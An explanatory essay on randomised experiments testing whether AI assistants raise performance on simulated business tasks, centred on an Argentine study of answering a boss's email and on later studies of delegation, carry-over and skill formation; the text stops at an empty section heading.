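# Evidence that AI assistance raises productivity in business tasks, and how far the virtual-assistant experiments generalise

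## How these experiments work and what they measure

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists and management researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether AI helps people do office work better. Many use a *business simulation*, a realistic but invented work task, such as replying to a worried manager or planning a new product, where no real customer or employer depends on the answer. Researchers give the task to a few hundred people. Some can consult a *virtual assistant*, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text of its own), and the rest work without one. The researchers then score everyone's work.

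On simulated business tasks, people with an AI assistant produce better work on average than people without one, and they usually finish sooner. But a better reply to an invented email might mean either that the assistant helped the person think, or that it wrote a good email and the person pasted it in. We also can't conclude much from a gain on one email alone about whether a whole job gets done faster, a firm earns more, or anyone's pay changes.

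The main example below is an experiment in Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had adults answer a fictional boss's email with or without a virtual assistant. Understanding this and similar experiments requires some background on how researchers compare people and what their scores mean.

### Random assignment

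Simply comparing office workers who use AI with those who don't would overstate AI's effect, because people who take up new tools early also tend to be more skilled or more motivated and might do better work without it.

Random assignment removes this problem. A computer randomly places each participant in the *treatment group*, which gets the assistant, or the *control group*, which does the same task without it. With enough participants, the two groups will have about the same mix of ability, experience and enthusiasm. If the treatment group then scores higher than the control group by more than luck would explain, the assistant is the likely cause.

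Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If weaker participants in the control group give up, the people who remain there are stronger than average, and the assistant will look less useful than it is. Careful researchers therefore check whether similar shares of both groups finish. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People without the assistant may lose motivation, which exaggerates the measured gain, or work harder, which shrinks it. If the treatment group also gets training or a better screen layout, its higher score reflects the combined effect of these and the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers show both groups the same interface, with only the AI features switched off for the control group.

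### Access and use

Some participants who are given an assistant ignore it, and some in the control group open a chatbot in another window, which is hard to prevent when they are at home. An experiment can therefore estimate the effect of being given an assistant separately from the effect of using one.

The *effect of access* is the average difference made by being offered the assistant, whether or not the person uses it. Economists call it the intention-to-treat effect. To calculate it, researchers compare everyone the lottery assigned to the treatment group with everyone it assigned to the control group, regardless of whether they used the assistant. If researchers moved the non-users out of the treatment group, they would again be sorting people by their own choices, and the groups might no longer be comparable.

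The *effect of use* is the difference the assistant makes to people who actually turn to it because they have it. Under certain assumptions, a simple division gives the answer:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share of treatment group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose the treatment group in an experiment, who are offered an AI assistant, score 1.5 points higher than the control group on a ten-point scale. In the treatment group, 90% used the assistant, and in the control group, 15% used a chatbot against the rules. The offer therefore changed behaviour for only 75% of people. If the whole 1.5-point difference came from them, the assistant raised their scores by 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 points. This calculation assumes that the offer affects scores only through use. The result applies only to people who used AI because of the offer, not to people who would have ignored the assistant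 or used a chatbot regardless.

Whether the effect of access or the effect of use is the more relevant figure depends on the decision being made. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for a department needs the effect of access, because some staff will never log in, while a worker deciding whether to use the assistant needs the effect of use. Cruces and colleagues report effects of access as their main results, as do most trials of this kind that follow good practice. These estimates are conservative when some people in the control group break the rules and use an assistant, because people given an assistant are then compared with a group in which some had one too.

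### Gains in standard deviations

One study marks answers out of 10, another out of 7, and a third counts errors. To compare them, researchers express gains in *standard deviations* (SDs). The SD measures how widely scores are spread, and is roughly the distance of a typical score from the average. The gain is then:

gain in SDs = (average of treatment group − average of control group) ÷ SD of scores

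If unassisted people average 5 points with an SD of 2, and assisted people average 7, the gain is 1 SD.

A gain measured in standard deviations (SD) can be read as a move up a ranking. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1 SD lifts an average performer from the 50th percentile of the unassisted group to about the 84th. A gain of 0.25 SD would take the same person to the 60th percentile, 0.5 SD to the 69th, and 2 SD to the 98th. The size of the move also depends on the starting point, since 1 SD takes someone from the 16th percentile to the 50th but someone at the 84th only to the 98th.

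These conversions are approximate because real scores have a floor and a ceiling and rarely follow a perfect bell curve. They also describe averages, so a 1 SD gain could mean that some people gained 2 SDs and others gained nothing.

The size of an SD depends on who took part. If an assistant adds exactly one point to everybody's score, that is a gain of 0.5 SD among a varied group of adults with an SD of 2 points. Among consultants whom one firm picked for similar abilities, the SD might be 1 point, and the same help would be a gain of 1 SD. To interpret a gain in SDs, readers therefore need to know which group's SD the study used. The Argentine experiment used the SD among control participants with less education.

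### Scoring the work

Researchers in this field measure the time people take, the quality of what they produce, or both. Time is easy to measure because the software records it. To measure quality, a judge has to score the work against a *rubric*, a marking scheme that lists what earns points. For a business email, the rubric might give points for finding the cause of the problem, more for proposing a workable remedy, and others for clear and correct writing. Researchers ought to fix the rubric before they see the answers and apply it identically to both groups. Otherwise, they could start to reward whatever the assistant does well.

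Human graders should be *blind*, or unaware of which answers came from which group. Otherwise, a grader who expects AI to help may mark its users generously, and one who dislikes it may mark them harshly. Blinding is never quite complete, because chatbot prose has a recognisable style. Having two or more people grade the same answers at least shows how much the marks depend on the grader.

Grading a thousand emails by hand is slow, so some researchers have a language model apply the rubric instead. Cruces and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Because such a model can give the same answer different marks each time, they ran the grading ten times and averaged the results. The assistant in their experiment was also an OpenAI model, and a grader might favour text that resembles its own. So they repeated the grading with models from Anthropic and Google, and had two economics students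 mark a random tenth of the answers by hand. The students did not know which group each answer came from or that some participants had used AI, though the researchers told them not to mark down answers that seemed suspiciously good. Their marks correlated with the AI's at above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

That is good evidence that the AI grader applied the rubric as a person would, but it does not show that the rubric rewards the right things. Fluent, tidy text can earn marks for clarity and organisation even when the thinking behind it is weak, and an employer would learn little from a score that rose for this reason.

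A high score is also different from high *productivity*, which in economics ordinarily means output per hour of work. If a report takes 60 minutes alone and 45 with an assistant, at equal quality, the time falls by 25% and output per hour rises by a third, from one report to one and a third. If the report still takes 60 minutes but earns a better mark, the number of reports per hour doesn't change. The better report may be worth more to the firm, or it may be worth the same because the old one was good enough, and the rubric doesn't measure this difference in value.

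Speed can also mislead, because timing a quick draft doesn't capture the half hour a colleague might later spend correcting an error in it. Papers in this literature often use "productivity" loosely, for any improvement in speed or marks. The Argentine paper has the word in its title, although its main outcome is a quality score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) point out in *AutoAnalysis* that converting all results to standard deviations puts gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale but doesn't make them equivalent for practical decisions.

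### Augmentation and synergy

So far the comparison has been between a person with an assistant and a person without one. A third possible condition is the assistant working alone.

In an invented example, a person working alone scores 5 out of 10 on a task, the AI working alone scores 8, and the two together score 7. The partnership is a success compared with the person alone, because it gains 2 points, but not compared with the AI alone, which scores 1 point higher. The person has presumably overruled some of the AI's good suggestions or mixed sound paragraphs with weaker ones.

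Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, name the two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than a person without it. *Synergy* means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. In the example, augmentation is +2 and synergy, measured against the stronger of the two, is −1. If the pair had scored 9, augmentation would have been +4 and synergy +1.

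The relevant comparison depends on the decision being made. Where law, ethics or safety requires a human to do the work, it is augmentation, the gain over the human working alone. Where an employer could let the AI answer the email unaided, augmentation can make the partnership look better than it is. On this task and by this rubric, the worker's involvement made the answer worse than the AI's own, even though the 2-point gain looks like a reason to give the worker AI.

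In most experiments, the researchers never tested the AI alone, so the results can't be compared with what the AI would have done by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that collects published experiments and pools their effect sizes. An effect size here is one measured difference between groups, in standard deviations. The system had gathered 1,955 of them by October 2026, but only 171, or about 9%, came with a score for the AI working alone. Those 171 may come from unusual experiments, which limits what they can show about the rest.

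The omission is a little surprising, since testing the assistant alone would be easy for many written tasks. A researcher could paste the task into the assistant, collect its answers, and have them marked along with the participants' answers. The result would depend on the instructions given to the assistant, so a careful researcher would try several sets. Without such a test, a study can show that assistance helped, but not how much the person contributed.

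### From simulation to live work

The experiments differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a job.

The online simulation is the least realistic setting. Researchers recruit people through survey companies or similar panels, and each person does a short task, often for a bonus that depends on their score. The researchers choose the task, the assistant and the rules, and everyone faces the same conditions.

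A workshop with a firm's own employees is closer to real work. Consultants or managers spend a few hours on a case that resembles their usual tasks. They bring professional skill and may care what their employer thinks of the result, but the case is invented and no client will act on the answer.

The most realistic experiments take place in live work. A company gives an assistant to some of its staff, or researchers give one to some small-business owners, and the researchers track what happens over weeks or months. They can measure outcomes that matter to the business, such as customers' problems solved or money earned, but they give up much of their control. Staff with the assistant may pass its best answers to colleagues in the control group, which narrows the measured difference, and the supplier may update the model halfway through. To limit the sharing, researchers sometimes randomise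 whole teams instead of individuals, but this requires many more people.

*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between controlled experiments and trials in real workplaces. Controlled experiments are strong on *internal validity*, which is confidence that the assistant caused the difference. Workplace trials are stronger on *external validity*, which is how far a result holds for other people, tasks and settings.

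An experiment's results can fail to generalise for several reasons at once. The participants may be more comfortable with computers than the workforce in question. The study may last only an hour, too short for people to learn the assistant's weaknesses or grow dependent on it. The model may be out of date by the time the paper appears, and a newer one could help more or help different people. The task may also be simpler than real work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call a task complex if it meets at least three of four conditions: it needs specialist knowledge, its goal is unclear, its parts depend heavily on one another, or it requires a lot of knowledge of the particular workplace. By their count, more than 70% of the experimental studies use simple tasks. For example, participants may be asked to write an email and given all the relevant facts, although finding those facts is a large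 part of many office jobs.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a useful template for stating a result with all its conditions. The statement specifies the participants, the task, the period, and how much access to a particular assistant changed the score compared with working without it. A claim that goes beyond those conditions needs further evidence.

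Realism doesn't guarantee external validity, however. A trial in a real call centre may still be a poor guide to a law office, or even to a call centre in another country. Firms also hire people who resemble one another, so researchers can learn little from a trial inside a firm about how an assistant affects people with very different schooling. Cruces and colleagues therefore chose an online simulation, giving up the realism of a workplace to compare people whom one employer would seldom hire for the same job.

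## The Argentine experiment: answering a boss's email with a virtual assistant

Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues had 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 answer an email from a fictional boss asking why part of a business was doing badly. About half had a virtual assistant on the same page as the task. Those with the assistant wrote much better answers than the others and finished slightly sooner. People with less education gained the most, so economists now cite the experiment in debates about whether AI could reduce inequality.

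### The participants

Three survey companies invited panel members to take part on a computer rather than a phone. The researchers split them into two groups by education. The 520 people in the lower-education group had finished secondary school but completed less than half, or none, of a university or other post-school course. The 654 in the higher-education group had completed more than half of such a course, and 71% of them had finished one. The researchers drew the line at halfway because public higher education in Argentina is free and has open admission, so many people enrol and complete very little. The results barely changed when the researchers moved the line or left out everyone with an unfinished course.

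On top of the panels' usual payment, participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about US$18) in supermarket gift cards. That was more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage for a session that took 21 minutes on average, so they had good reason to try. The researchers paid the full amount to the best-scoring third, half to the middle third and nothing to the rest. They ranked people only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI.

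### The email and the report

The researchers wrote three versions of the task, set in a burger delivery business, an office cafeteria and an online appliance shop, and gave each participant one at random. A short report attached to the email contained all the necessary facts, and no version required specialist knowledge.

In the burger version, the participant helps manage a restaurant with a North and a South branch, which sell only through a delivery platform. The boss, Ramiro, writes that customers are giving the North branch low ratings because their food arrives late. He asks whether the platform is causing the problem, whether North has more orders than South or a bigger increase in orders, and whether anything else in the report helps explain the delays. He also wants a suggestion for fixing them.

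The report contains a graph of daily orders at each branch, a list of average times and a table of staff. According to the list, an order takes an average of 54 minutes at North and 40 at South. Most of the 14-minute difference comes from the kitchen, where preparation takes 29 minutes at North and 18 at South. Accepting an order takes only one minute longer at North and delivery takes two minutes longer, so the platform explains little of the delay.

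The staff table suggests that the root cause is inexperience at North's grill. Each branch has two grill cooks, but North's have worked there for two weeks on average, and South's for four months. This is easy to miss because the bottom row of the table gives an average for all staff of 11.6 months at North and only 6 months at South. North's average is higher because its cleaners and burger assemblers have been there for a year or more.

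The other versions also require people to combine facts from different parts of a report. One cafeteria sells fewer lunches because most employees at its site can work from home on Fridays. The appliance shop sells too few fans and heaters because its promotional emails advertise them at the wrong time of year.

### The assistant

The treatment group had a chat window connected to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers had already loaded the report, including the graph, but not the boss's email, so participants had to type or paste Ramiro's questions into the chat to get answers. They learned this in a short tutorial with an unrelated exercise about a map of South America. The researchers also told them that the assistant was optional and that they could copy its text freely.

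Loading the report in advance made the assistant easier to use than it would be in many offices. The control group saw the same email and report. The researchers told everyone not to leave the page, look things up or ask other people for help.

### What a weak and a strong answer contain

Each answer received a mark out of 10 for content and another for writing. Content counted for two-thirds of the overall score and writing for one-third.

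For content, participants could earn up to two points for each of the boss's three questions and four more for their solution. The solution earned one point for addressing the root cause, up to two for being concrete, and one for being realistic. If nothing they proposed addressed the root cause, they got no points for the solution. For writing, they could earn four points for organisation, three for clarity, two for spelling and grammar, and one for tone.

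Suppose a participant replies that the platform's couriers are slow and the restaurant should switch to a competitor. The participant has misread the delivery times, not mentioned orders and proposed a remedy for the wrong problem, so the reply might score zero for content. The researchers also gave zero for writing to any reply under 200 characters. A longer, more polished version might earn 7 out of 10 for writing, but only 2.3 overall.

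A strong answer would use the preparation times to show that the delay happens in the kitchen, use the graph to compare the branches' orders, and identify the new grill cooks as the likely cause. It might propose that an experienced cook from South spend two weeks training them. This proposal is concrete, realistic and aimed at the cause, so it could earn all four solution points. With full marks for content and 8 for writing, the overall score would be 9.3. A vaguer proposal, such as "improve training at the grill", would lose points because it lacks detail.

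### The results

The table shows effects of access. Zero is the average score of lower-education participants working alone.

| Outcome | Without assistant | With assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, lower education | 0 | 1.242 SD | +1.242 SD |
| Overall score, higher education | 0.548 SD | 1.382 SD | +0.834 SD |
| Gap between education groups | 0.548 SD | 0.139 SD | −0.408 SD |
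| Found root cause, lower education | 49.5% | 84.1% | +34.6 points |
| Found root cause, higher education | 64.7% | 88.1% | +23.4 points |
| Time taken, lower education | 10.7 minutes | 9.7 minutes | −1.0 minute |
| Time taken, higher education | 10.4 minutes | 8.9 minutes | −1.5 minutes |

These are large gains. If scores followed a bell curve, the assistant would have moved the average lower-education participant from the 50th percentile of unassisted lower-education participants to about the 89th. It would have moved the average higher-education participant from the 71st percentile of that same group to the 92nd.

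Better prose explains only part of the improvement. Content scores rose almost as much as writing scores did, by 1.166 SD in the lower-education group and 0.777 SD in the higher-education group. The rise in root-cause detection is especially useful evidence, because better writing alone can't explain it. But we can't tell from this result whether the participant or the assistant found the cause.

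The assistant changed the quality of the answers more than the time spent on them. It saved about 15% of the time in the higher-education group and about 9% in the lower-education group, where the result was statistically weak.

The researchers' best-known result is that AI closed 75% of the education gap. The calculation is:

share of gap closed = (0.548 − 0.139) ÷ 0.548 ≈ 0.75

This figure has a wide margin of error, so the assistant might have closed the whole gap or left around 0.3 SD of it. There is strong evidence that the gap narrowed, since a change this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time if the assistant helped both groups equally. But the evidence that a gap remained is weaker. The remaining 0.139 SD has a p-value of 0.110, meaning that a difference at least that big would appear about 11% of the time even if the two groups performed equally well with the assistant.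 Researchers usually require less than 5%.

The maximum score may also have made the gap between the education groups look narrower than it was, because people who started higher had less room to improve. With the assistant, about 21% of higher-education participants and 13% of lower-education participants scored at least 9.75 out of 10. Most participants scored below that, however. The gap also narrowed by a similar amount when the researchers had an outside colleague rank the answers against one another, using a chess-style rating with no maximum.

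### From access to use

In the treatment group, 81% of lower-education and 86% of higher-education participants used the assistant. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 11% and 15% of the corresponding control groups used AI against the rules. Dividing each gain by the difference in use gives a rough effect of use:

lower education: 1.242 ÷ (0.81 − 0.11) ≈ 1.77 SD

higher education: 0.834 ÷ (0.86 − 0.15) ≈ 1.17 SD

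Offering the assistant raised its use by about 70 percentage points in both groups, so the difference between their gains doesn't come from one group using it much more. Anyone who sent even one message counts as a user, and the estimates depend on the assumption that the tutorial affected scores only by encouraging use. That seems reasonable, since an exercise about a map is unlikely to help anyone diagnose a slow kitchen.

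### Problems with the design

The platform randomly assigned 1,795 people, but about 35% don't appear in the results, nearly all because they didn't finish. The researchers found little sign that this made the two groups unequal. Completion rates were 64% in the treatment group and 66% in the control group, and those who finished in each group had similar ages, schooling and work experience.

These checks could miss differences in who quit. Some people may have quit the control group because the task was hard, while others quit the treatment group because the tutorial was tedious. The numbers would match even though different kinds of people had left. This could shift the exact estimates, but only a large hidden difference could produce gains of this size. We also can't learn much from the experiment about people who would never do such a task on a survey website. The companies invited 74,449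 people, and fewer than 2% of them ended up in the final sample.

Another problem was that some control participants probably cheated by using AI. The platform saved each answer every minute and recorded when participants left the page. Among control participants who had left the page, the researchers looked for direct signs of AI use, such as fragments of a chatbot conversation, and for answers that suddenly grew by more than 75 words. They classified about 13% of the control group as probable AI users.

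This method would wrongly flag someone who drafted a reply in a word processor and pasted it in, and it would miss someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyped it. Any undetected cheating would mean that the reported gains understate the true effect of using AI. If 20% of lower-education controls had used AI, for example, the estimate would rise from 1.77 to about 2.04 SD.

GPT-5-mini's marking seems fairly reliable. Across the ten rounds of grading, the highest and lowest marks differed by less than 1.5 points for 83% of answers. The measured gains were somewhat larger when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did the marking and somewhat smaller when Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 did, but the difference between the education groups' gains hardly changed. The outside colleague also built new marking procedures without seeing the detailed rubric or knowing who had used AI, and again found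 that the assistant raised scores and narrowed the gap between the groups.

A more important weakness is that neither the paper nor its appendix gives a score for GPT-4.1 working alone. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that people did better with the assistant than without it (augmentation), but none on whether they did better than the assistant would have done alone (synergy). That score would be particularly useful because many participants submitted the assistant's text unchanged.

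### Does AI level the workforce?

The assistant narrowed the education gap, an example of *levelling*, in which weaker performers catch up with stronger ones on the same task. Lower-education participants with access to GPT-4.1 even outscored higher-education participants without it, by about 0.7 SD.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, found no such levelling between education groups in the UK. In July 2023, they gave three tasks to 1,041 working-age adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Participants improved a rude workplace email, judged two essays about universal basic income and answered questions about a difficult text. Encouragement to use ChatGPT raised scores by 0.61, 0.41 and 0.92 standard deviations respectively, but graduates and non-graduates gained about equally.

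Cruces and colleagues, citing a later version of the UK paper, say that performance without AI didn't differ by education in that study, so there was no gap to close. This is only approximately true in the 2023 draft, where graduates without AI scored 0.16 to 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale in all three tasks. Only the difference on the difficult text was statistically detectable, and only by a lenient standard. The gap was much larger in Argentina, where the researchers designed the tasks to be challenging for people with less schooling.

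The UK result is also imprecise, because only about 210 participants had no degree. On the difficult text, the graduates' gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 points smaller to 0.4 points larger than the non-graduates'. One standard deviation on that task was about a point, so it is hard to rule out levelling nearly as large as Argentina's. The British participants also used their own ChatGPT accounts, with no report loaded in advance. The two experiments are therefore compatible. AI may level performance when education makes a large difference to a task and the assistant can supply what less-educated people lack, but we shouldn't expect this on every office task.

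Even if AI often narrows performance gaps on individual tasks, its effect on inequality depends on who gets to use it. Lombardi, a co-author of the Argentine experiment, argues in *Will AI Democratize Skills?* that AI could let people with little formal training do work that used to require much more education. But Lombardi warns that educated workers already use AI more, and that the companies pushing hardest to adopt it are mostly in highly skilled sectors such as technology. AI may also be reducing entry-level hiring, which would give less-educated workers fewer chances to use their improved abilities. Lombardi therefore wants governments, schools and businesses to invest in training and broader access.

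The assistant's effect on the education gap depends on who has access to it. The gap fell from 0.548 to 0.139 SD when both education groups had the assistant, but it would have grown to 1.382 SD if only the higher-education group had it.

Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, accepts the experimental results but objects to using them as evidence about overall inequality. Everyone in these experiments does the same task, whereas people with different skills usually do different tasks in real workplaces. A junior lawyer might draft memos while a partner advises clients, and many low-paid service workers do little that a chatbot can help with. If AI mostly raises the productivity of well-paid office workers, it could widen the gap between occupations while narrowing gaps within them.

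Lichtinger's other main objection is that a trial which gives workers an assistant can measure augmentation but not automation. In the Argentine experiment, a person had to answer each email, with or without AI. A real employer could have the AI answer it and never hire that person. In earlier research with Hosseini, Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it reflects hiring decisions, which the simulation leaves out.

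I find this objection persuasive as a limit on what the experiment shows, though it doesn't count against levelling on the task itself.

Lichtinger also describes how AI could reduce inequality outside the experiments. If AI lowers the expertise an occupation requires, more people could enter well-paid jobs, and the added competition could hold down pay at the top. The Argentine result fits this possibility, since less educated people with the assistant outperformed more educated people without it, but employers would still have to hire less educated people for those jobs.

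Cruces and colleagues decline to predict how wages or inequality will change across the economy. They measured what people could do on one self-contained task when both groups had the same assistant and the same brief training. They expect that levelling could weaken or reverse on work that depends more on dealing with other people, and that more capable models could change which group gains most. Even with equal access, participants didn't use the assistant equally effectively, because the more educated ones tended to give it more detailed instructions.

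## How participants used the assistant, and what remained when it was removed

A participant in the Argentine experiment could paste the boss's email into the chat window, submit the assistant's answer with little thought, and earn a high score without understanding why the burgers were late. This would be *delegation*. Cruces and colleagues recorded every conversation to see what participants asked for and how much of each reply they used, and questioned everyone afterwards with the assistant switched off.

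Most users let the assistant write the email, and users had only a small advantage over the control group on the later questions, which they answered without it. In several other experiments, by contrast, people who had used AI did worse once they lost it.

### What participants typed and submitted

Of the 562 people in the treatment group, 471 used the assistant. They each sent it about three messages, around 800 characters in total. About 67% asked it to draft the answer, while about 6% asked it to extend or edit a draft of their own.

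The researchers had a language model compare each conversation with the email the participant finally sent. In 64% of cases, the email consisted entirely of the assistant's text. In another 28%, participants mixed pasted passages with their own writing, and in 6% they paraphrased the assistant's text. Fewer than 2% of participants used none of it.

Copying on this scale doesn't prove that people delegated. The rules allowed copying, so participants had no reason to retype a good draft. Someone might have read the draft, checked its figures against the report and pasted it because it was right. The logs record only what people typed, so they can't show how carefully anyone read the reply.

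Both education groups asked the assistant for help with about 61% of the task, weighted by the marks available. But 70% of lower-education users submitted only the assistant's text, compared with 60% of higher-education users. Higher-education users were also more likely to develop the task over several substantial messages (22% against 14%). The evidence that they gave more detailed instructions is weaker.

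In the burger version, a bare request might be "why is the North branch slow?" A more detailed one would include Ramiro's whole email, which the assistant hadn't seen, and ask for figures supporting each answer and a comparison of several possible fixes.

Together, the researchers' measures of use account for about 49% of the variation in scores among users. The share of the task for which people asked for help accounts for 42% by itself. These are only correlations, so they don't show that teaching people to paste in the whole assignment would raise their scores a lot, though it might. For example, conscientious people may both paste in every question and check the replies, and their higher scores may come from the checking.

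Users who submitted the assistant's text whole scored about 0.1 SD higher than those who mixed in their own words, and about 0.7 SD higher than those who paraphrased. This gives little support to Cruces and colleagues' suggestion that the more educated users scored slightly higher partly because they combined the assistant's text with their own. Perhaps people edited most when the assistant had given them a poor draft, but there is no sign that editing raised scores under this rubric. Better requests to the assistant are a more likely explanation for the more educated users' higher scores.

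### The questions after the assistant was gone

After participants submitted the email, the researchers asked them to imagine meeting the boss a week later. In the burger version, the boss, Ramiro, has been ill and hasn't read the email. He is about to go into a meeting and wants a brief explanation of why the North branch is getting low ratings. The participant's written reply made up half of the follow-up score. The other half came from two multiple-choice questions about the report, such as whether North had more grill cooks than South. Participants knew in advance that questions would follow and that their pay depended partly on their answers.

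*Carry-over* is the part of a gain that remains once the assistant is gone. In the lower-education group, people who had been given the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than the control group on the follow-up. In the higher-education group the difference was 0.071 SD, which could easily be chance. The whole gain came from the written reply, where the lower-education group gained 0.237 SD. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had been given the assistant did very slightly worse in both groups, though this could be chance. They were a little better at stating the diagnosis but no better at remembering the report.

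The 0.171 figure and the 1.242 SD gain on the email come from different tests, so their ratio, 14%, is not the share of the gain that survived. It is fairer to compare only the root cause, which both the email and the written reply required. With the assistant, lower-education participants did roughly 0.7 SD better at finding the cause in the email. Minutes later, their advantage in explaining it was about a third as large. The two marking schemes differ a little, but it seems that many participants sent their boss a correct diagnosis that they couldn't then repeat.

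Cruces and colleagues are right not to call the remaining gain learning, because a person who has just read that the grill cooks are new can repeat it without being able to work out such a cause on their own. To test learning, the researchers would have had to give participants a different business problem that needed the same reasoning, ideally days later. A follow-up question about the same burger problem a few minutes later mostly tests whether participants took in the answer they had sent.

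### Did it matter how much effort people put in?

The researchers also looked for signs of delegation by splitting the treatment group in two ways. Participants counted as highly engaged if they spent more than the median time on the task, and as heavily assisted if they asked for help with more than the median share of it. Those who never used the assistant counted as having had little assistance.

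| Engagement (time on task) | Assistance requested | Score on the email | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1.878 SD | 0.732 SD |
| Low | High | 1.972 SD | 0.065 SD |
| High | Low | 0.926 SD | 0.490 SD |
| Low | Low | 0.554 SD | −0.154 SD |

As before, zero is the average score of lower-education participants who worked alone. The whole control group, across both education levels, averaged about 0.16 SD at follow-up.

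Heavily assisted people wrote equally good emails whether they hurried or not. After the assistant was removed, those who had taken their time scored 0.732 SD, while those who had hurried scored 0.065 SD, slightly below the control group. This is consistent with the hurried users having delegated the task, submitting a good answer without absorbing it.

In the table, people who took longer tended to score higher on the follow-up, however much help they had received. The slower people scored 0.67 SD higher than the faster ones among the heavily assisted, and 0.64 SD higher among the lightly assisted. Cruces and colleagues conclude that carry-over is concentrated among people who combined heavy assistance with sustained effort, but because the two differences are almost the same, the pattern may have little to do with AI.

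Participants chose how long to spend on the task, so those who worked slowly may have been more careful readers or had better memories. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but none of these measures care or memory. Time is also a rough proxy for engagement, since someone can leave a page open without working on it. A proper test would randomly assign some users to explain the assistant's answer in their own words before submitting it.

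### Giving up sooner

In the Argentine follow-up, participants answered questions about a problem they had already worked on. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) instead tested people on new problems, in three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two experiments used fractions, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test.

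The treatment group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, depending on the experiment, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

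| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: treatment / control | Skipped: treatment / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment has a flaw that probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the treatment group could reach 3 by copying the assistant's answers. The exclusions, including a few for failing an attention check, removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the treatment group, leaving a stronger control group. In the repeat, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The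 evidence that people did worse after the AI was removed is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they gave up sooner depends mainly on the reading experiment, which was the smallest.

In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of the treatment group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Asking for answers may not have caused this gap, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The 12% who said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group. Not using the assistant can't explain their higher score, since the control group had no assistant either. More likely, people who were good at fractions or keen to practise chose not to use it. The groups had scored about equally on the initial test, but that test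 had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing problems solved in seconds, they may feel that working alone takes unreasonably long. They also miss the chance to discover what they can do by themselves. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had just practised on a dozen problems and many people in the treatment group hadn't. If so, using the assistant reduced how much they practised without eroding their ability.

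### Learning a new programming tool

For a worker who has to learn something on the job, missing that practice could be a serious disadvantage. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts involved, reading code and finding errors.

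The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.738 SD. It wasn't clearly faster either, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions for the assistant. The biggest difference on the quiz was in finding errors. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

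The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns. The four people who just had it write the code finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took about 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are too small to do more than suggest what to test next, and again people chose their own approach.

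One of the six patterns is a reason for caution about the Argentine measure of engagement. Four programmers repeatedly asked the assistant to find and fix their mistakes. They took the longest, about 31 minutes, and had the lowest average score, 24%, but would have counted as highly engaged by the Argentine measure.

Other programming studies have found no such harm. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues gave three tasks to 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Access to ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling them. Right after each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood it at least as well as the control group, and better on several tasks. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in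 AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes work led by Patrick Bassner, in which AI likewise improved university students' performance on programming tasks without making a significant difference to their conceptual understanding.

### Consultants and patent lawyers

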